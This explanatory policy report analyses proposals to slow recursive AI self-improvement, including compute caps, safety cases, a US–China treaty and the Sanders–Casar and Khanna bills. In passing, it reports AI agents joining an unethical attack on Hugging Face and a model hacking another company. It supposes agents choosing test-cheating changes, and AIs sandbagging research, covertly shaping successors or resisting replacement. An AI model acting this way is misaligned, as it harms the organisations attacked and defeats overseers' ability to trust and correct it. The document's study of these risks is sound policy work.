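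Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He expects dangerous models to go ahead anyway, with official approval.

Without a good method, strict reviewers would reject every case, and the rule would amount to a pause. Westover's prediction that reviewers would approve everything assumes that they would give in to pressure, which is plausible when a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars. Amodei is more hopeful and, by Mowshowitz's account, believes that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If Amodei is right, companies should eventually be able to write honest safety cases that pass.

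Safety cases also give officials more room for favouritism than caps do. An official who disliked a company could find its safety case unconvincing, and the bias would be hard to prove. A cap sets the same limit for every company, which is a serious advantage after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Congress could cap every company's computing power and let a company exceed the cap if reviewers approved its safety case. A company whose case they rejected would continue at the slower speed the cap allowed instead of stopping, so the reviewers would face less pressure to approve it. But the regulator would still need a separate power to shut down a model that had proved dangerous.

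### Slowing down only past a threshold

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He distinguishes it from a pause, which he thinks would leave the country worse off when work resumed. Pacing means choosing to go faster or slower depending on how well society can cope. But until the word has an agreed meaning, supporters will promise benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents will attack rules that nobody has proposed.

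Lifland sorts the proposals by whether they are conditional. A 10% research cap that always applied would be unconditional. A safety case makes the slowdown conditional, so it might apply to some companies and not others, and might change from week to week for the same company.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a conditional scheme in August 2026 in response to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The letter asked the US government to help develop tools to pace automated research. IFP found good evidence that companies were moving towards fully automating research, but was less sure how much that would speed up AI progress or how dangerous the result would be.

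Its scheme would first specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use those resources to spread existing AI more widely, including through scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It could also use them to make further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defences against them.

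Dean and Larsen would move the chips to much the same places, but from the start and by a fixed amount. IFP would wait for evidence of danger, and even then AI might improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to prevent daily jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Mythos Preview.

This scheme might appeal to people who disagree about how far automation will go. Someone who doubts that AI can greatly speed up research should expect companies never to cross the threshold, and so has little to lose by agreeing to one. But the scheme needs a quick way to tell when a company has crossed a threshold, and even METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic produced only a wide range. By the time officials agreed that a company had crossed one threshold, it might have crossed the next one too.

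Starting early also slows useful work before the danger is clear and may use up some of the US lead. Even the AI Futures Project's staff disagreed in August about whether to start an aggressive slowdown immediately. Some thought it was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good. They all supported trying a moderate version so that companies and officials could learn how to run it.

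IFP makes 23 recommendations for preparing for the slowdown, most of which would be useful even if it never came. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. CAISI would also lead a consortium with industry to develop ways of checking what AI chips are doing, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who worked on the report, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly if the government does it badly.

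### Would China overtake?

Each of these schemes would limit American companies but not Chinese ones. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work.

The larger number comes mostly from computing power. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much as leading Chinese ones. IFP calculated that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It estimated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by distilling American models.

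A ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese companies also gain in other ways from following American ones, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can buy training data and exercises cheaply months after American companies paid full price, and they can copy research methods already shown to work. Spies can also steal secrets.

The estimate assumes, among other things, that capabilities will keep growing with computing power as they have before, and that China has closed the gap by following rather than by using its chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk finds the efficiency explanation unconvincing, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. There is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps, and IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The public gap may also understate the real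 one, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. The article's author would add about two months for this.

As a rough calculation, if a 16-fold advantage gives the United States a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth a little over three months. A cap that cut research from 66% of American computing power to 15% would divide the advantage by 4.4, to about 3.6-fold. The lead would then fall to about six months, or to three if China still won back half of it. This assumes that Chinese companies don't change how they divide their own chips. A cap would therefore remove much of the lead but not all of it, which agrees with ChinaTalk's overall conclusion.

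A complete halt would be riskier. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have no new American work to copy. It suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were.

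Slowing down might even protect America's lead over China if companies used the time to improve security. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let American companies keep building models but make them wait longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or grow. But the American companies could use the unreleased models for research during that time, so the rule would not slow self-improvement.

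Better defences against distillation would also help. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but this gives less protection when the model writes software, because customers still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, and rivals can train on those. Chinese companies seem to have gained most from American models in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automated research.

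### Two rivals and a shared catastrophe

Even a country with a secure lead may not want to slow down if it expects its rival to race. Game theory can show when that fear leads both sides to a result neither wants.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to start full RSI. If neither starts, each scores 0. If only one starts and there is no catastrophe, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both start and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win, so each scores 0 on average. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, whichever of them caused it. The table shows the average scores for two levels of danger.

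| What the countries do | Catastrophe risk of 5% if one starts, 8% if both do | Catastrophe risk of 15% if one starts, 20% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one starts | 4.5 for that country, −14.5 for the other | −6.5 for that country, −23.5 for the other |
| Both start | −8 each | −20 each |

When the danger is lower, each country does better by starting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries start and score −8, although both would score 0 if neither started. Each would want to cheat on a treaty even if it fully trusted the other, so the treaty would have to detect cheating early or punish it enough to wipe out the gain of 4.5.

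When the danger is higher, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to start, since starting would lower its score from 0 to −6.5. But if it expects the rival to start, it will start too, because it would then score −20 rather than the −23.5 it would get by holding back. In this case the countries mainly need reassurance, so reliable inspections might be enough. Anthropic's position fits this pattern, since it says it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same.

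With these scores, starting alone is not worthwhile if the risk is above about 9%. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would, but only if both governments believed it. If one put the risk at 5% and the other at 15%, the first would still want to start. The size of the prize is also uncertain, as Conitzer's doubts about the evidence for full RSI suggest.

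In practice, rivals choose repeatedly whether to slow down or keep racing. The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies all trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each watching whether the others followed. But it calls this arrangement very fragile, because one defection could restart the race.

### A treaty on chips and research

Lifland expects safety research to take far longer than the US lead would allow. He notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay, as if a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. If China refused a deal, Lifland would have American companies resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

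*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes an earlier draft treaty that would ban developing AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have since drafted a broader agreement, which Dean and Larsen call Plan S. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe systems.

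The MIRI draft would limit the number of operations used in training. To enforce the limit, the countries would track AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and check how they were being used. The draft would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The countries could use several kinds of verification, so they wouldn't have to trust each other's promises.

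Inspectors would have to find fairly small groups of chips. Suppose the limit were 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about nine and a half months. They would fit in about 125 servers, which are much easier to hide than the largest data centres.

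The limits on research are meant to slow the discovery of more efficient methods, which could eventually let a hidden group of chips train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap on computing power. But a researcher can work out a better method on paper or test it on a few chips, and many of the same ideas are useful in harmless AI. To enforce the limits, governments would have to monitor scientists as well as data centers, and some would probably abuse that power.

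The drafters believe the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now. They accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

The AI Futures Project also warns that during a long agreement, countries could build up huge numbers of chips that they weren't allowed to use for developing AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all those chips to research at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had slowed down. The longer a treaty limited the use of chips but not the number each country could own, the more dangerous its collapse would be.

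Checking a government is also harder than checking a company. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could examine its records, and the company probably wouldn't tamper with its own hardware. A state could tamper with its hardware, or interfere with chips before they reached the data centre. The AI Futures Project therefore wants inspectors to have physical equipment, such as devices that monitor traffic between chips. If that equipment isn't ready when countries reach a deal, they may have to switch off most of their AI chips until it is, so both governments have a reason to pay for IFP's verifiable data centre now, even if they don't expect a treaty soon.

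### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but nothing they have announced resembles the MIRI draft. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. According to Reuters, China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

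The incident channel could be valuable if something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border, because each government could tell the other that nobody had ordered it. The channel wouldn't show either government how the other was using its chips. IFP wants the two countries to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. They could begin that work without agreeing on a cap.

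## Bills to ban self-improving AI or require a permit to develop it

Two proposals in Congress would start with the United States alone, whereas the MIRI draft would need at least two governments to agree. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and halt work on advanced models until a new federal department can issue permits. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving models until a new agency approves them.

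### Where the licensing idea came from

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licence. He said the agency might, for example, test whether a model could copy itself and escape. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified alongside him, preferred rules on particular uses of AI.

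In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to stop after release, and the abilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licences as a stronger way to make developers comply. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the advocacy group ControlAI proposed both licences for developers and a ban on autonomous self-improvement.

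Permits have had some Republican support too. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced that September, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and require developers to take part before deploying it. The federal review that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. They narrowed the main definition between those dates.

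*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" people's across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under the later version, the system must *exceed* human performance in *most* domains, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

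The change matters because the first version might have covered chatbots already on sale, which match most people at translation, programming and exam questions. But a court applying the second version would still have to decide which people to compare the system with. A model could match an average adult fairly soon but might take years longer to match the best expert in each field. The court would also have to count domains, and the answer could depend on whether it treats mathematics as one domain or many.

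A system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test it directly. Testers could measure hacking, deception and the ability to raise money, but they could still disagree about whether a system with those skills could overthrow a government. The answer also depends on what the company has connected the model to, since a model can do much less without internet access.

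The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The article describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

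If Roll Call is right, the precursor rule could be broader than the ban on superintelligence. It could cover a program that bluffs at poker, because bluffing deceives people, and a coding agent that rewrites its own tools, because that arguably modifies its functions. The list of precursor abilities would be sensible as a reason for closer inspection, but it would need much tighter wording if the law made those abilities illegal.

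### The pause and the permits

The bill would stop work on "advanced" AI as soon as it became law. Stan reports that a system counts as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 operations. In the EU, reaching the same threshold only brings extra duties. The EU code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could soon pass it, so the pause could affect many companies besides the leading ones.

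A fixed threshold would also miss efficient models, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. If the new department could redefine "advanced", it could lower the threshold as training methods improve. But it could also use that power to halt a particular company's work, so Congress should require it to publish its evidence and apply the same definition to everyone.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until 2013. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so if the new department also took a year to open, China could catch up during the pause.

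The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. A fixed end date would prevent the president from prolonging the pause, but it would make companies more likely to wait for the deadline than to help the department get started. It might be better for Congress to set minimum rules itself and let the pause end for companies that could show they met them.

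After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. If internal use needs no separate approval, the department would have to control it through the development plan, for example by requiring the company to state whether the new model would help build the next one.

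After approving a system, the department could still order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative if it was dangerous, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. For an open-weight model, officials could enforce such an order only on the copies they could find.

Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals who don't work for a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating the law. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. That standard suits AI training better than intent, because a developer can't be certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. But experts disagree widely about the risk, so a jury might struggle to decide whether an executive had ignored it or honestly judged it to be small.

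Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. This penalty may rarely be used, since it would also harm customers, staff and defenders who rely on the company's models. Smaller fines would probably be more useful to a regulator for ordinary breaches.

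### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his bill in late September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, but The Next Web had not seen its text. Public accounts therefore rest on press reports of the summary, and the wording could change once Khanna introduces the bill.

According to Stan, the ban would cover any model that recursively improves itself *or* independently alters its core objectives or the controls for containing it and shutting it down. Common Dreams describes a ban on AI capable of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input. In most cases, this difference could decide whether the ban applies. Under the Common Dreams description, a model that made its successors much more capable but kept the same objectives would not be banned.

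Unlike the Sanders–Casar pause, Khanna's ban would last until federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the activity. After that, a company could presumably apply for permission to run a self-improving system, so the ban would become a permit requirement. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches, and regulate the chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. Unlike the evaluators now at Anthropic, they wouldn't need the company's invitation.

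Stan reports that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If that list is complete, it leaves out Meta, even though one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. A list of companies would also go out of date quickly. Congress could instead define the group of companies by research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

Employees would commit a crime if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. This would make responsibility clear and give engineers a good reason to refuse an order to turn off the logs. But testers often need some safeguards off, as in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and they could be punished unless the law exempts authorised tests. The exemption shouldn't cover logging or containment, which testers need most when the other safeguards are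 off.

Developers would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. An insurer could probably price the risk of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not the "civilizational extinction risk" that Khanna told CNBC about, because no one would survive to file a claim. The nuclear industry has a milder version of this problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but also limits their total liability. The insurance requirement also wouldn't cover models that a company never releases.

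### Four test cases

*Recursively self-improving* can describe very different kinds of work. The term can apply to a coding assistant that speeds up a company's training pipeline, an agent that runs experiments on training methods and selects the best, a model that generates training data for its successor, or an agent that designs and trains a successor with no human help.

| Case | Pause on advanced AI, if the new model passes 10^25 operations | Precursor rule on systems that can modify their own functions | Khanna's ban on recursive self-improvement |
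|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Caught | Probably not caught, because it changes the pipeline and not itself | Probably not caught, because people direct the work |
| Agent that selects experiments | Caught | Unclear | Unclear |
| Model that generates training data | Caught | Unclear | Probably not caught if people choose the data and run the training |
| Agent that builds a successor unaided | Caught | Probably caught, if the successor counts as part of the same system | Probably caught |

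The Sanders–Casar pause applies to all four cases because of the successor model's size. It would also apply to a company whose staff wrote all the code themselves for a model that large. If the successor used fewer than 10^25 operations, the pause would apply to none of the four cases, including the one in which the agent worked unaided. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so it would apply only if the agent or its successor were superintelligent.

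Casar wants to catch the fourth case. He says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". On a call with reporters he called this target "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But a ban on the capacity would be broader than a ban on its use. It would also cover the first case if a company owned a model that could build a successor alone but used it only as a coding assistant.

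Khanna's ban has the opposite problem. When an agent builds a successor, a company could argue that the improvement isn't recursive until the successor builds another model. If a court agreed, the company could complete the first step, which may be the last one that people could easily stop. The bill should therefore define the prohibited act as building even one successor.

The second case is the hardest because people may still appear to be in charge. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments, and each has a 2% chance of producing a change that cheats the test rather than improving the model. If cheats always score highest, there is an 87% chance that the agent will pick one. A person who sees only the winning change and its score would probably approve it, so their approval would do little to protect anyone.

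Training data generated by a model can also pass on traits that a reviewer can't see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared when the two models shared the same starting parameters, so it may not apply to a successor trained from scratch. But the finding weakens the assumption that a successor is safe if people choose its training data.

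A clearer rule would apply whenever an agent decides which changes to the successor's training method or data to adopt, even if a person signed off on the result. It would cover the second and fourth cases, and the third when nobody could meaningfully check the data. It would not cover the coding assistant as long as people chose what to build and understood the result, which is roughly what comprehension audits would test.

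Sherman used the phrase less carefully in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed a statutory definition covering AI that "may possess" various properties. The definition lists "recursively self-improving AI" among signs of "ambition", next to hacking and misalignment. It doesn't explain the phrase, and "may possess" would cover systems that might have a property as well as systems that do.

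### Ban or permit?

A ban makes some enforcement easier. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Once they had done so, finding even one such missile was enough to show a violation, so inspectors didn't need to count them. A pause on all training above 10^25 operations would have a similar advantage, because the regulator would only have to establish that such a run was happening, without judging whether it was safe.

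The permanent ban on superintelligence lacks much of that advantage, because an inspector can't tell whether a model is superintelligent without testing it, and by then the company would already have built it. The bill provides for the department to supervise the model's destruction, but a system that could overthrow the government might be hard to destroy.

A permit requirement lets useful work continue if the regulator can tell safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose 100 models apply, 5 of them are dangerous, and the regulator's test correctly classifies 90% of each group. On average, the regulator would reject 4.5 of the dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of rejections would be mistakes. It would also approve one dangerous model for every 200 applications. A complete ban would stop all the dangerous models and all the safe ones.

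Critics object to the Sanders–Casar bill because of that trade-off. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Narrower systems might still produce some of those breakthroughs, but work on larger general models would stop.

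Even some groups that worry about superintelligence hesitate to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". But the bill's endorsers include a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer, who was speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

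Whether a ban or a permit is better depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how good the tests are. For cyberattack, a permit seems workable, because regulators can get some evidence from cyber ranges and people could usually still respond after a mistaken approval. The case for a ban is stronger for full RSI, because the tests are much weaker and a mistake might be permanent. But the ban would have to be temporary or narrow, because a broad one would also stop the ordinary automation now used throughout AI research.

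Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would improve the tests first. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it the month after the Hugging Face attack. It would monitor how well frontier systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. Monitoring wouldn't stop a company that made a dangerous discovery, but a permit office would need the same measurements.

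### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Both bills assume that a capable AI might improve itself if people let it. The law professor Peter Salib questions this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI with its own goals would face the same risk from a more capable successor that people face. The successor might have different goals, and might get rid of the original or stop it from achieving its goals. An AI smart enough to see this would have good reason not to build a successor until it knew how to align one.

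If Salib is right, an AI is less likely to start runaway self-improvement for its own purposes than Good's argument suggests. It might still improve itself if it had solved the alignment problem, or if it wasn't clever enough to recognise the danger. It might also do so because its developer told it to, and this exception matters most for the law. Claude already helps build later versions of Claude because Anthropic asks it to.

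A ban that covered only models that improve themselves "on their own" could miss the more likely danger, which is a company ordering a model to improve itself. Congress would need to regulate the company as well as the model.

An AI that is reluctant to build its successor could also be dangerous. It might pretend to be worse at research than it is, or secretly train the successor to share its aims. An embedded auditor should therefore see any objections a model raises to a training run, and a company shouldn't be allowed to train the model to stop objecting without explaining the objections. An objection might be a warning about the successor or show that the current model has aims nobody intended.

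Today's models may not act as Salib predicts. Agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was unethical, and most joined in anyway. An AI might likewise understand that its successor could replace it, but still carry on because finishing the task seemed more important. Salib also assumes that an AI cares about its own goals or survival over the long run, which may not be true of a model that mostly tries to complete whatever task it has.

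Legislators therefore have little reason to relax the rules because of his argument, but researchers could test it. They could ask a model to help train a successor with different aims and see whether it refuses, complies or quietly interferes.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Like the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in January if it doesn't pass before then. They said in September that it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, which Democrats have now done.

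Winning control of Congress helps Democrats mostly by letting them schedule hearings and votes. The outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, will no longer decide what reaches the House floor. He hoped that any limits on AI would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported the bill, and a ban this broad would probably lose some Democrats.

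President Trump would very probably veto either bill. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would "encourage" superintelligence and not rein it in. Even if every Democrat voted to override the veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A court would use the definitions in the bill, so the administration's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" wouldn't change what the bill covers. But a voter who had picked up that usage might reasonably think that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban all AI.

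Supporters could attach a narrower rule to a bill that Trump wanted to sign, or that Congress could pass over his veto. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021, with many Republican votes. A temporary ban on full RSI or a monitoring programme would fit into such a bill more easily than a new cabinet department. Both parties have shown some interest in oversight. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

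### Asking a court to stop development

A lawsuit reported in November 2026 seeks to halt AI development without waiting for Congress. In a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, or a real and imminent risk of one, that the court could prevent. Fear of a future catastrophe, shared with everyone else, is a weak basis for a claim.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the planet. An appeals court ruled against them in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm didn't entitle them to sue and that the US government, which they had sued, didn't control the collider.

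Someone suing an American AI company would have a better case on both points, because the company controls its own models and those models have already broken into other organisations' systems. But a judge could respond to the break-ins by ordering better containment rather than a halt to development. Hugging Face could have asked for such an order in July, using its own server logs as evidence. A member of the public who wanted to stop a company from building its next model would have to prove, before the model was trained, that it was likely to cause harm.
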